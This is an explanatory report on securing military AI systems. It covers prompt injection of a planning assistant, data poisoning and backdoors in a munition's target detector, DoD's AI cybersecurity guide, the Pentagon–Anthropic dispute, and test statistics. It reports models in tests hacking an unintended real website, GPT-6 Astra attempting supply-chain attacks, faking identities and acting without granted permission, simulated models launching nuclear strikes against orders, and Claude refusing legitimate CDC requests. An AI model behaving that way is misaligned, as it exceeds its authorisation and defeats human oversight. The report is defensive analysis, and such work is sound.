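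Axios also describes a case at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. In an exercise involving a fictional company, OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake. They hacked a real website with the same name as the company, so the name in their instructions was not enough to keep them on the right target.

OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, behaved similarly in simulations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, which draws on OpenAI's documentation, describes independent evaluations in which Astra attempted supply-chain attacks on open-source software maintainers. Such attacks tamper with software that other people will install. Astra also created fake identities, and it sometimes asked for permission and then continued without receiving it.

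Socket also describes Astra as far better at cybersecurity than GPT-5.6 Sol. A more capable agent can do more damage when it goes beyond its task, even if it doesn't do so more often.

These results don't predict how often the brigade's assistant would exceed its task, because a hacking challenge rewards breaking into things, while a planning assistant would have different work and, ideally, fewer tools. The missing classifiers matter less for military use, since a force that buys a model for offensive cyber operations doesn't want filters that block hacking. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov's real-time safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt and can't intervene. AISI's tests are therefore most relevant to military cyber agents and least relevant to a tool that only summarises reports.

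A model without any tools can still give dangerous advice. Help Net Security describes a study in which five models, including GPT-4, played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. In a later study of twelve models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. The models in both studies are now old, and a role-play has no real consequences. But a staff that plans to use a model for advice in a crisis should test the current version for a tendency to escalate, because limiting the model's tools would not remove that tendency.

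### Commercial models or separate military ones

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue that commercial foundation models give an enemy more ways to attack a military system. Outsiders can poison the public data that these models learn from, as the Anthropic and AISI experiment with 250 documents showed on a small scale. Many people also rate a model's answers during training, and a dishonest rater could push the model towards bad ones. Military buyers normally require traceability, a record of everything that went into a system and who handled it. Developers of commercial models can't supply this record for web data or for many outside workers.

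If a contractor fine-tunes a public model for targeting, an enemy can also experiment on the public version and then try the same attacks on the military one. Khlaaf and colleagues claim that attackers can always construct inputs that work on all existing foundation models. Attacks on language models do often transfer, but "always" is too strong for a tool whose surrounding software, data and extra training the enemy has never seen. They also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". The Pentagon has since moved towards using such models in operations.

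One argument for commercial models is that few defence ministries could train a model as capable, and a weaker one makes more mistakes even when no enemy interferes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting in February 2026 that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", even though he was in a dispute with the company. Commercial suppliers can also pass serious vetting. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks, and Claude received authorisation for sensitive unclassified work. Such vetting covers the company, its staff and its cloud service, but it can't show that the model will resist a planted article.

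A separate military model would improve traceability if the ministry controlled the data, but it would leave other problems unsolved. Khlaaf and her co-authors concede that it would still make errors and that an enemy who sees its outputs could still extract information from it. It would also still receive instructions and documents in one input. Separate models therefore make most sense where traceability matters most, such as in targeting. For a tool that drafts routine reports, strict permissions on a commercial model are a cheaper precaution.

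### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A force that depends on a vendor's model may lose availability even without an attack. The vendor can release a version that behaves differently, restrict how customers use the model, or stop supplying it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised all three possibilities.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance that AI makes possible. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth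 announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. A Pentagon memorandum of 5 March gave the department's components 180 days to remove the products from all systems.

The Pentagon's four-page written security case warned of backdoors and claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a military operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael also wrote that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contradicted most of this. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it can't access it, change it, shut it down or see what users type. The model doesn't change on its own. A new version replaces the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner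 workings are opaque. On 27 August, the court ruled that the designation was unlawful and was retaliation for the company's public criticism.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, on a parallel designation under a different law. That law covers risks from any person, while the law in the California case concerned adversaries (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The majority did not need the claim about tampering after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, and that Claude had refused some government requests. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the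 judges found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing.

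The fear of refusals has some basis. Claude refused prompts from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, although they were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. Refusals that come from training are part of the model's weights, so they can happen even in a sealed headquarters with no connection to the vendor. They can happen with any company's model, but a force can look for them by testing the requests it expects to make. Anthropic's contractual bans, by contrast, could not have stopped Claude during an operation, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

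Supporters of the Pentagon reply that a force shouldn't have to argue with a supplier about lawful missions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, which the California court agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to treat the company as a threat. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials warned that developers will hesitate to adopt safeguards if adopting one the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

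The immediate threat to the availability of tools built on Claude came from the customer's own government. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but replacing a model takes work even when the supplier cooperates. A different model responds differently to the same instructions, so the military has to retest every tool. If one team needed three weeks to retest each of ten tools, the change would take 210 days, a month longer than the Pentagon allowed.

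The example brigade could prepare by running the model on its own computers, with a contractual right to keep using a tested version for a fixed period. That protects it against a vendor's decision, but not against an order from its own government. To prepare for such an order, it needs a wrapper that works with more than one model, and a second model that has already passed the same tests. The second model also needs its own security testing, so doing this for every office tool would be too expensive, but it is reasonable for software that helps to direct weapons.

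### Limiting what a compromised model can do

Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore planted text or keep to its task, so the brigade has to limit the consequences of a failure. The most useful control is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the data and tools that its current task requires. The assistant that reads local news doesn't need to send messages or assign tasks to drones. The wrapper and the network have to enforce this limit, because a written instruction is only more text in the model's input and the model may not follow it. Somebody also has to check that the limit works, since Irregular's exercise had internet access that it was not supposed to have.

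Least privilege makes the assistant less convenient. An officer may have to copy a location from the summary into the tasking software by hand, and under pressure somebody will ask to connect the two. The brigade should treat the connected assistant as a new system with new risks, since the connection moves it several rows down the table of permissions.

An agent can keep more of its tools if untrusted text is handled separately. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe a system called CaMeL that divides the work between two models. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other extracts facts from the untrusted documents but can't call any tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks each fact's source, and checks that source against fixed rules before every action. CaMeL completed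 77 percent of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system.

In the brigade's case, separation would prevent the planted article from adding a step, such as sending a message, because the plan is made before any model reads the article. The article could still supply a false location for the depot. A rule could help, such as one that blocks any drone task based only on public sources. Separation also works better for predictable requests than for open-ended ones, where the next step depends on what the documents contain.

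Requiring human approval for consequential actions reduces some of the remaining risk. The wrapper should block each such action until an authorised person approves it, instead of relying on the model to wait, since Astra sometimes went ahead without an answer. The approver also needs the original reports, because a planted article that misled the model could also mislead someone who sees only the model's summary.

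Approval works only if the officer has time to examine each request. With 100 minutes a day, an officer could spend 30 seconds on each of 200 requests, or 10 minutes on each of 10. Thirty seconds is enough to read a recommendation, but not to find the patrol report it left out. The brigade should therefore let the assistant search and summarise without approval, and require the officer's approval only for actions that move drones, release secrets or bring a strike closer.

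Logs help the brigade find out what went wrong and how far it spread. They should record every input, document, tool request and approval, and be stored where the agent can't alter them. The brigade has to keep them itself, because a vendor in Anthropic's position can't see what military users type. If an officer discovers the planted article, the brigade can use the logs to find the other recommendations that drew on it and withdraw them before anyone acts on them. Logs are less reliable as evidence of why a model did something. Help Net Security warns that a model could follow every required procedure on the record while its internal reasoning took a different course, so a clean log doesn't prove that the recommendation was sound.

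## Security work from first requirements to disposal

Signed updates, separate keys and limited permissions protect the example fleet only if somebody puts each in place at the right time. The munition's computer, for instance, needs its signature check before the factory builds the first unit. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (DoW), has a method for organising this work. The second version of its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) lists safeguards for each stage of an AI system's life, from acquisition to disposal.

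### How far the Guide binds anyone

Most of the Guide is advice. DoD's organisations may choose the safeguards that suit them, but they still have to follow the department's cybersecurity policy, which requires an official to authorise every system before use. The Guide does not apply retroactively, so if the example munition were already in service, its developer would not have to redo earlier work, though DoD recommends using the Guide for upgrades and annual reviews. The Guide also sets no performance standard, so a munition could satisfy all of it and still mistake tractors for armoured vehicles.

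The Guide adapts DoD's general process for securing computer systems, the Risk Management Framework. In September 2025, DoD announced a faster model to replace that framework, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. The new model has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, from the department's chief information officer (CIO), matches each phase to steps of the old framework, so work done under the Guide should carry over. In July 2026, the CIO's online library still listed both the Guide and the old framework.

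DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a binding instruction from September, makes part of the Guide compulsory. Developers of the department's own software may use only AI tools whose makers followed the Guide's cybersecurity requirements. This rule would cover a coding assistant that helps to write the munition's steering software, but not the munition's detector. Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026) reports that code written by AI counts as unverified input and that a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. The instruction also requires organisations to set and monitor performance benchmarks for each "AI-enabled capability", but this requirement is in a paragraph about software development, so it may not cover a weapon's detector. Congress has separately ordered a security framework that will bind AI contractors,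 as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains.

### From threats to controls

The Guide's appendix lists the threats at each stage, most of them from ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI that the research organisation MITRE maintains. It then lists controls, which are specific safeguards from a standard catalogue, such as a rule that two people must approve a change. It marks whether each control applies to the model, to the infrastructure layer (the hardware, storage and network that host the model), or to both.

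The lists are good reminders. The design list, for example, includes provenance checks for the model, which a team used to securing ordinary servers might forget. But the lists are a poor guide to priorities. For systems in use, the appendix gives 23 threats, one paragraph of general advice and more than 100 controls, without matching controls to threats. The munition's developer would find evasion among the threats and input validation among the controls, but input validation would not reject a picture of a painted truck, because the picture is a valid input. DoD describes the appendix as a starting point.

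For the example munition, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | Input | Responsible person | Evidence | If the program skips it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the harm | The munition's mission and a list of its data | System owner | Ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability | Training images sit on an unprotected server |
| Set the boundary | A diagram of every connection | System owner | A defined boundary and agreements with outside systems | Two offices each think the other guards the update server |
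| Design infrastructure and data handling | Ratings and known threats | Program manager | Contract terms and a data security plan | The contractor owes only what the contract happens to mention |
| Develop the model | Images, labels and a base model | Lead data scientist | List of components, scan results and test results | Nobody can trace a bad image after delivery |
| Deploy | All the earlier evidence | Authorizing official | A signed authorization and a list of open weaknesses | Nobody has accepted the risk, so the force may not use the munition |
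| Monitor | Logs and reports from units | Head of the fleet's cybersecurity team | Alerts and annual reviews | An enemy's pattern keeps working until somebody notices by luck |
| Decommission | An inventory of every copy | System owner | Destruction records | Scrapped boards help the enemy to attack the next model |

The Guide often names groups instead of individuals. It lists seven groups for model development, including data scientists, legal teams and end users, so each could assume that another has done the checks. A program manager is the natural choice to assign the tasks, since DoD's *Cybersecurity for Acquisition Decision Authorities and Program Managers* (2020) already covers how these managers should handle cybersecurity risk during acquisition.

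### Rating the harm and setting the boundary

The system owner first asks how much harm would follow if each kind of information lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Reasonable ratings for the munition might be:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training images | Low | High | Low |
| Detector weights | Moderate | High | High |
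| Datalink keys | High | High | High |
| Tonight's search area | High, but only for days | High | High |
| Flight logs | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

The training images are the easiest to underprotect. They are already public, so a team that thinks mainly about secrecy might leave them on an ordinary server, where someone could alter them to plant a backdoor in all 1,000 munitions.

The ratings measure how harmful a loss would be, not how likely it is, so the weights do not get a lower rating just because the force should expect to lose them eventually. Ratings can change. If an update caused the munitions to store video of friendly positions, the confidentiality rating of the flight logs would rise from moderate to high. DoD recommends reviewing the ratings at least whenever a system needs a new authorization.

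The authorization boundary determines what one authorization covers. It should include the munition, the ground station and the update server, because an enemy could reach the whole fleet through the ground station or the server. Drawing the boundary around the munition alone would mean less paperwork, but it would leave both of them out. The training computers can have a separate authorization, since different people run them.

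When data crosses a system's boundary, such as when a mapping agency supplies navigation images, DoD requires a written agreement that describes the connection and how both sides secure it. These agreements also prevent false alarms, because defenders who don't know about a connection may mistake its normal traffic for an intrusion.

### Controls the detector can inherit

A model in a guarded data centre inherits controls such as locked doors, staff log-ins and encrypted disks from the infrastructure layer, so its developers don't have to provide and document them again. The developers also need to see that layer's known weaknesses, because the model is exposed to them too.

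The detector inherits different protections once it moves from the data centre to the munition. During training, the data centre's guards protect it. On the munition, it loses that protection but can inherit encrypted storage and verified start-up if the on-board computer has them. A developer who copies the data centre's evidence into the munition's file would claim protection that no longer exists. No infrastructure layer can protect the detector from a backdoor in its own weights.

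### Designing and developing the detector

DoD wants cybersecurity staff to help write the requirements, and the contract to include them. The munition's contract could require the supplier to name the base model, provide a fingerprint of every image file, report any intrusion, and help retrain the detector if someone finds a flaw. The team should begin a data security plan before it buys anything. The plan might specify who may add, label or delete images, and who checks their work.

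DoD also says that suppliers must meet the same security standards as the organisation that uses the system. A contract can require this of a company, but the publisher of a free image collection on the web has no such contract. The developer has to check those images itself or do without them.

During development, the team scans the software for known flaws, fixes what it finds, and then tests the detector again. This retest is needed even if the detector's weights haven't changed, because fixes to other software can affect its performance. For example, a security patch might replace the library that shrinks each camera frame to the size the detector expects. If the new version blurs the edges slightly more, the detector might find 88 percent of vehicles instead of 92 percent.

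The scans search for published software flaws, so they can't establish that a model's weights are safe. No list of published flaws will include a flaw in the weights that lets a yellow diamond hide vehicles from the model. DoD therefore also calls for testing in realistic conditions with a simulated opponent.

### Authorization and the list of open weaknesses

Authorization to operate is a named official's formal acceptance of a system's remaining security risk. The munition goes through the full authorization process. The detector needs only a cybersecurity assessment, which DoD calls Assess Only, rather than a separate authorization. The assessment results go into the munition's file, along with the detector's source, training history and test results. The force can therefore replace the detector without repeating the full process for the munition.

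Weaknesses that remain go into a plan of action and milestones, which lists what is wrong, who will fix it and by when. Suppose testers find three weaknesses in the munition: the ground station has a default password, all 1,000 munitions share one datalink key, and nobody knows where 4,000 of the 50,000 training images came from. The crew can change the password the same day. Separate keys might need three months of programming, and retraining without the doubtful images might take six weeks. The official could refuse authorization, or allow only training flights until the team has finished both jobs. Under DoD policy, a system whose developers skipped steps can get only a limited authorization with conditions.

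A list with deadlines does not ensure that anything gets fixed, as GAO's 2018 review showed. The munition's conditional authorization should therefore expire on the last deadline, so that the fleet is grounded if no one acts.

DoD concedes that there is no single standard for how much evidence is enough, so two officials could reach different decisions on the same file. The authorizing official is not responsible for the detector's performance, although the test results should inform the decision. Someone else has to accept the risk that even a secure detector will mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle, and the program should name that person. *Outpaced*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, calls the authorization process a major barrier to fielding secure systems quickly.

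### Logging with an unreliable link

DoD policy requires monitoring, and an official who waives it has to justify the decision in writing. The usual tools, such as network scans and annual reviews, suit a headquarters better than a munition, which may spend a year in a crate, fly for 20 minutes and destroy itself.

The munition therefore has to report during the flight, over a link that the enemy may jam. Over 20 minutes, video at 4 megabits a second would total 600 megabytes, while a 50-byte summary every second would total only 60 kilobytes and could get through in short bursts. In *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems*, Camacho (2026) recommends recording unfamiliar inputs, breaches of confidence limits, and every time a safety rule intervenes. Camacho works for Parasoft, which sells software testing tools, but the list is sensible. The munition should also record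 its detector version and any commands it rejected.

Each summary can include a fingerprint of the one before it, so that a missing or altered record leaves a visible break. A break doesn't show whether jamming, a fault or tampering caused it. The munition should also encrypt its logs, since they show where the force was searching.

The logs that arrive make the detector look better than it is, because the force loses the most records where jamming is heaviest, and an enemy who jams a depot may well be disguising it too. If 300 of 1,000 flights send back no logs, the force can learn little from the other 700 about how the detector performs in the most dangerous places. Some recoverable drones with the same camera and detector could fill part of the gap by storing full logs and bringing them back.

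An enemy can also target the monitoring itself. DoD warns that an enemy may flood a system with junk data to make monitoring more expensive. A few dozen cheap decoys that trigger warnings every night could lead analysts to ignore the warnings, much as the operators in GAO's review ignored an alarm that was always red.

### Telling drift from attack

Drift is a loss of accuracy when conditions move away from those in the training data, such as when snow covers vehicles that the detector learned to recognise in summer. An attack can look the same in the logs. Investigators can narrow down the cause in four steps.

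1. They compare the fingerprint of the installed weights with the approved one. If they differ, somebody installed the wrong file or tampered with it.
2. They run a fixed set of reference images through an unused munition from the same batch. If the results have changed, the fault is in the software or settings around the weights.
3. They compare the detector's results with an independent count, for example from a reconnaissance aircraft.
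4. They examine the missed vehicles for something in common.

The second step depends on the detector giving the same output for the same input. A detector with fixed weights normally does this on the same hardware, apart from tiny rounding differences. Its results vary in the field mainly because no two camera frames are identical. Camacho writes that deep-learning models, unlike ordinary software, do not give the same output for the same input, which is misleading for a detector of this kind.

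The third step matters because a missed vehicle triggers no alarm. Suppose the aircraft counts 40 vehicles in a sector. A detector that normally finds 90 percent should find 36, give or take two, but this one finds 24. Chance can't plausibly explain the shortfall, so investigators examine the 16 misses. If 14 of the vehicles were under snow, drift is the likely cause. If 14 carried the same new netting, the enemy has probably found a way to hide vehicles from the detector. Sometimes the missed vehicles carry white netting in the snow, and investigators can't tell which cause is responsible.

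Whatever the cause, the force can protect people during the investigation by not letting the munitions attack without a link. The long-term repair depends on the cause. Ordinary pictures of snow may fix drift, but an enemy who designed one successful net can design another, and the force also needs to know whether the enemy has captured a munition to practise on.

### Updates and renewed authorization

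According to DoD, adding a model to an authorized system does not usually require a new authorization, but a change in the level of risk should. The authorizing official decides. For the munition, that might work out as follows:

| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| New search area or navigation images | Routine use under the existing authorization |
| Software patch, same weights | New scan and a retest of the detector |
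| Detector retrained on the same kinds of data | New assessment of the detector, usually under the same authorization |
| First training on battlefield footage | Official decides, with good reason to require a new authorization |
| Munitions that learn by themselves | New authorization |
| New type of target | New authorization and a fresh review of the weapon |

The table treats software patches more lightly than new data sources because engineers can usually compare two versions of a program line by line, but can't usefully compare two sets of model weights that way.

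A signed update can still be bad, so two people should have to sign each one. DoD lists this control for both models and infrastructure. The force can then install the update on 20 munitions, fly some of them, and extend it to more only if those perform well.

DoD's lists include both keeping previous configurations and removing previous versions of software. Both make sense if they apply in different places. Headquarters keeps the old detector in case the new one fails, while the munition deletes it. To restore the old detector, headquarters signs its weights again under a higher version number, so the munition can accept them without breaking its rule against older versions.

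Updates also take time. If technicians have to open each crate and can update 40 munitions a day, updating the whole fleet takes 25 days. During that period the fleet contains both the old and new versions, and commanders need to know which version each munition has.

### Retraining on data the enemy can influence

Footage from the front is the best material for correcting model drift, but the enemy chooses much of what appears in it. The enemy can exploit this without hacking anything, especially if the force takes shortcuts when labelling the footage.

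Suppose the developer collects 5,000 new frames and, to save time, lets the current detector label them. The enemy has covered some trucks with a net that hides them from the detector about half the time. These trucks appear in 300 of the frames, and the detector misses them in 150, which enter the training set labeled "no vehicle". Retraining on those 150 frames teaches the detector to associate the net with "no vehicle". It will probably miss the trucks more often, which would make its next round of labels worse.

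Human labellers would catch many of these trucks, but not the ones that people also find hard to see. The developer can also limit how many frames come from any one place, and hold new footage for a few weeks until other sources confirm what was there. The developer should run both the old and new detectors on a trusted test set that contains no recent battlefield footage and has extra images of netted vehicles. If the new detector finds more vehicles overall but fewer netted ones, the developer should find out why before releasing it. These measures don't establish a safe number of bad images, because nobody knows in advance how many it takes to create a working backdoor.

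DoD advises owners to define the conditions for retraining before a system enters service, and notes that the point at which a model stops learning affects its attack surface. Camacho describes two arrangements. In the first, developers retrain the model elsewhere and upload it after validation. In the second, the platform runs two models, one operating while the other learns, and the learning model takes over only after it meets set criteria. A large aircraft that returns to base could use the second arrangement. The first is better for a munition that flies once, because it has little time to learn and nobody on board to check the result.

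Scaleout's approach, in which devices train locally and share model updates, is somewhere between the two. It saves bandwidth and keeps images off the network, but if headquarters receives only changes to the weights, its labellers never see the netted trucks.

### Safe fallback

A munition needs a safe response when its software detects a problem. Camacho recommends guardrails, ordinary rules that check a model's inputs and outputs. If the camera's data are corrupted or the detector's confidence is too low, the system can switch to simpler software, restrict its own actions, or return control to a person.

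The munition can return control to the operator only while the link works. If the link fails, it could keep searching without attacking, then fly to an empty area the operator chose before launch, erase its keys and crash there. Erasing the keys earlier would prevent the operator from regaining control if the link came back. DoD lists a related security control, under which a failing system ends in a known state.

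An enemy who learns what triggers the fallback can trigger it on purpose. Flashing lights or odd patterns around a depot might make target identification uncertain enough that every munition turns away, which would protect the depot without hiding it. For a weapon that can attack without human approval, turning away is still a better failure than attacking on an uncertain identification. Commanders should record these flights as possible enemy interference rather than technical faults, or they may never notice that all their munitions turn away from the same depot.

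### Reporting incidents and withdrawing the fleet

DoD's controls for systems in use include incident training, incident handling and a response plan, but leave the details to the system's owner. Crews need to know what to report, such as a rejected command, a sudden change of target or a munition that fails to return. They should also leave a suspect munition as it is, because reinstalling the software may fix the fault and destroy the evidence.

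Under the 2026 instruction, vendors must also report critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities within a period that the chief information officer sets. For the munition, the same duty should cover a backdoor in the base model, even if no one classes it as a software vulnerability.

Withdrawing the fleet has to be faster than repairing it. Because an update takes 25 days, the fleet's commander should be able on the first day to prohibit attacks without a link, stop all flights, or order all munitions back to the depot. If half the fleet has a detector from another supplier, the order may need to cover only the affected half.

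Some units will not receive the order, so each munition's permission to attack without a link could expire after 14 days unless headquarters renews it with a new signed approval. If headquarters discovers a flaw and stops issuing approvals, even a munition in a forgotten depot loses the permission within 14 days. A unit cut off by the enemy would also lose the permission, perhaps when it needs it most. This drawback is easier to accept because the unit's munitions could still attack under an operator's control.

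An enemy who forged the withdrawal order could ground 1,000 munitions with one message, so the order needs the same two signatures as an update. An enemy could also try to provoke a genuine order by making one munition fail dramatically. The first step of withdrawal helps here because it stops only attacks made without a link, so a commander can order it on weak evidence and still use the fleet.

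### Disposal

By the end of the fleet's service, 700 munitions might have exploded, 40 might be missing and 260 might be in storage. The owner has to destroy the memory in the 260, cancel all remaining keys, and assume the 40 missing ones were captured. DoD's instructions also cover the model's data, weights, test results and software packages. For data in a cloud service, the owner destroys the encryption keys, since nobody can be sure of finding every physical copy.

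Test results need particular care because a report showing which nets and angles defeated the detector would save an enemy months of experiments. The report stays useful to the enemy after the munition is retired if the next model uses the same images or base model. Contractors and laboratories may also hold copies, so the original contract should require them to delete those copies and prove it.

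If investigators later examine a strike that killed civilians, they will need the detector version, the logs and the test results. DoW also requires its organisations to keep managing official records after they retire the software. The owner should therefore keep these records in one encrypted archive with a named custodian, and destroy the rest.

### What a civilian standard leaves out

The closest civilian counterpart in the United States is the Cyber AI Profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025, according to the National Law Review. The profile adds advice on AI to the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework and, according to KPMG, gives each item a priority from 1 to 3. Similar priorities would be a useful addition to the Guide's long lists of controls.

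Under the draft, each organisation chooses measures according to its own needs and tolerance for risk. DoD's organisations have similar freedom, but an authorizing official must sign before they can use the system. For a technology that gives troops an advantage, the Guide adds an intelligence assessment and protection against tampering. These additions suit a product that its owner expects an enemy to capture. A bank that finds a flaw in its fraud detector can switch the model off on its own servers, but the munition's owner has to reach 1,000 copies, some of them in enemy hands.

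## Testing and how much it can prove

Most of the evidence in the munition's authorization file comes from tests. A test can prove that an attack works and put an upper bound on the weapon's failure rate in similar conditions, but it can't rule out attacks that nobody tried. The official who signs the authorization therefore needs to know how the testers chose their conditions, what they could examine, and which version of the detector they used.

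### From stored images to a trial against an opponent

Testers usually begin with the model alone and add the rest of the system in steps, because faults are easier to trace when fewer parts are involved.

| Level | What testers examine | Attacks they can reveal | Attacks they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | The detector alone, on stored images | Crude data poisoning, some backdoors, patterns added digitally | Anything that depends on the camera, the other software or the crew |
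| Integration test | The detector on the munition's own computer, with its camera and datalink | Altered settings, forged commands, old or unsigned updates | Hidden triggers that no test image contains |
| Red teaming | The whole system, as an enemy would approach it | Attacks that combine several weaknesses, and patterns designed for this detector | Attacks beyond the team's time, skill or access |
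| Operational trial | Real crews using the weapon against an active opponent | Jamming combined with decoys, and warnings that crews ignore | Methods that a real enemy is saving for a war |

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how the Pentagon conducts operational tests of AI-enabled systems, distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on one set and adjust its settings with another. They share a third with the testers so that both sides measure the same thing. The testers keep the fourth to themselves, and none of its images may appear in the other three. For the example detector, this independent set should include weather and vehicles that the training images lack.

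Keeping the independent set secret works less well each time the testers use it. If they report a score for every new version of the detector and the developer always keeps the best-scoring version, the developer gradually fits the detector to the secret images without ever seeing them. Adding new images to the set over time, which the manual lists as an option, reduces this problem.

In an integration test, engineers can run the same images through the full-size detector and the compressed one on the munition, then examine every image on which the two disagree. This would expose a changed setting that makes the software ignore half its detections. It would also expose a backdoor that compression activates, but only if some of the test images contain the trigger.

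A red team can combine weaknesses that look minor on their own. For example, it might use a default password on the ground station to reach the detector's settings, then lower the confidence threshold until the munition accepts buses as armoured vehicles. Testing the detector alone would not reveal this problem.

The operational trial adds people on both sides. The opponent should have nets, decoys and jammers, and be free to change methods between flights. The manual also requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. Testers of the brigade's planning assistant could plant an article in its news feed and count the officers who open the patrol report that contradicts it. The think tank CNAS (2025) points out that technical measures may not correspond directly to operational performance, so good scores at the earlier levels don't guarantee a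 good result here. A detector that finds 92 percent of vehicles in stored images is of little use if it finds them too late for the munition to turn.

### What 300 successful trials prove

Suppose that the munition fails with an unknown probability p, and that testers fly n independent trials without a failure. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

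(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A munition that fails 1 percent of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure only about 5 times in 100. The bound is therefore a cautious limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be much lower. If testers see one failure, they would need about 475 trials, instead of 300, to claim a rate under 1 percent.

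Proving a rate under 0.1 percent by launching munitions would take 3,000 of them, three times the entire fleet. Testers can instead fly the camera and detector repeatedly on a reusable drone. Those flights show how well the detector works, but not whether the warhead explodes.

The trials also have to be independent, so 3,000 frames of one video don't count as 3,000 trials. Even whole flights may not be independent. If 300 flights use only 30 trucks, and a detector that finds a truck once finds it every time, the evidence amounts to about 30 trials and the bound rises to 10 percent. Using a different munition for each flight provides better evidence about manufacturing faults, but it doesn't lower this bound because all the munitions have the same detector.

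Simulation can supply many more trials. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, calls live testing across all combat scenarios infeasible. It supports simulation, provided that testers keep comparing the simulator's predictions with physical results. Without that comparison, a million simulated flights might only show, very precisely, how the system performs in the simulator.

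### When the enemy chooses the conditions

The bound applies to conditions that arise in the same way as those in the trials. Suppose one in 10,000 combinations of net, light and angle defeats the detector, and testers choose their conditions at random. They have a 74 percent chance of flying 3,000 trials without encountering such a combination. Their claim that the failure rate is under 0.1 percent would be true, because the average rate is 0.01 percent. But an enemy who discovers that combination can use the same net every night at the right hour, and the munition will then fail almost every time.

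Running more random trials is a poor solution. Testers would need about 30,000 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing the combination once, and they can't see it at all if nobody thought to include that kind of net. Random trials are even less likely to include a backdoor's trigger.

Testers can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate for a particular attack. If they fly 300 independent trials against one net and the detector finds the vehicle every time, the failure rate is probably under 1 percent for that net in those conditions, but the result doesn't apply to other nets.

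### When the model changes after the test

A test result applies to the specific weights, compression and settings that were tested. After retraining, the 300 flights are evidence about the old detector. The retrained detector may keep most of the old one's strengths, but retraining can also make a detector worse at something it used to do well.

Live tests may not keep up with frequent updates. A test of 300 flights takes 30 days at ten flights a day. If the developer retrains the detector every month, the force will replace the tested version at about the time the testers finish.

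Replaying recorded flights through both versions of the detector is faster than running new test flights. Testers can study the cases where the two versions disagree, then fly new tests in similar conditions. But if the new detector would have turned the munition left where the old one kept it flying straight, the replay can't test the rest of the flight, because the recorded video no longer shows what the camera would have captured.

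The manual requires program managers to decide in advance what will trigger renewed testing after fielding. A new source of training images, a different camera and a new enemy net would all be sensible triggers for the munition.

### Red teaming and DARPA's SABER programme

Random trials measure average performance. A red team looks for the worst case, and ordinary trials can then measure how often the system fails in it. Suppose the team designs a camouflage net, and the detector misses the vehicle on 18 of 20 independent passes. The true failure rate against this net is then probably between 68 and 99 percent. Twenty passes are therefore enough to show that the net is dangerous, although twenty passes without a failure would prove very little about a munition's reliability.

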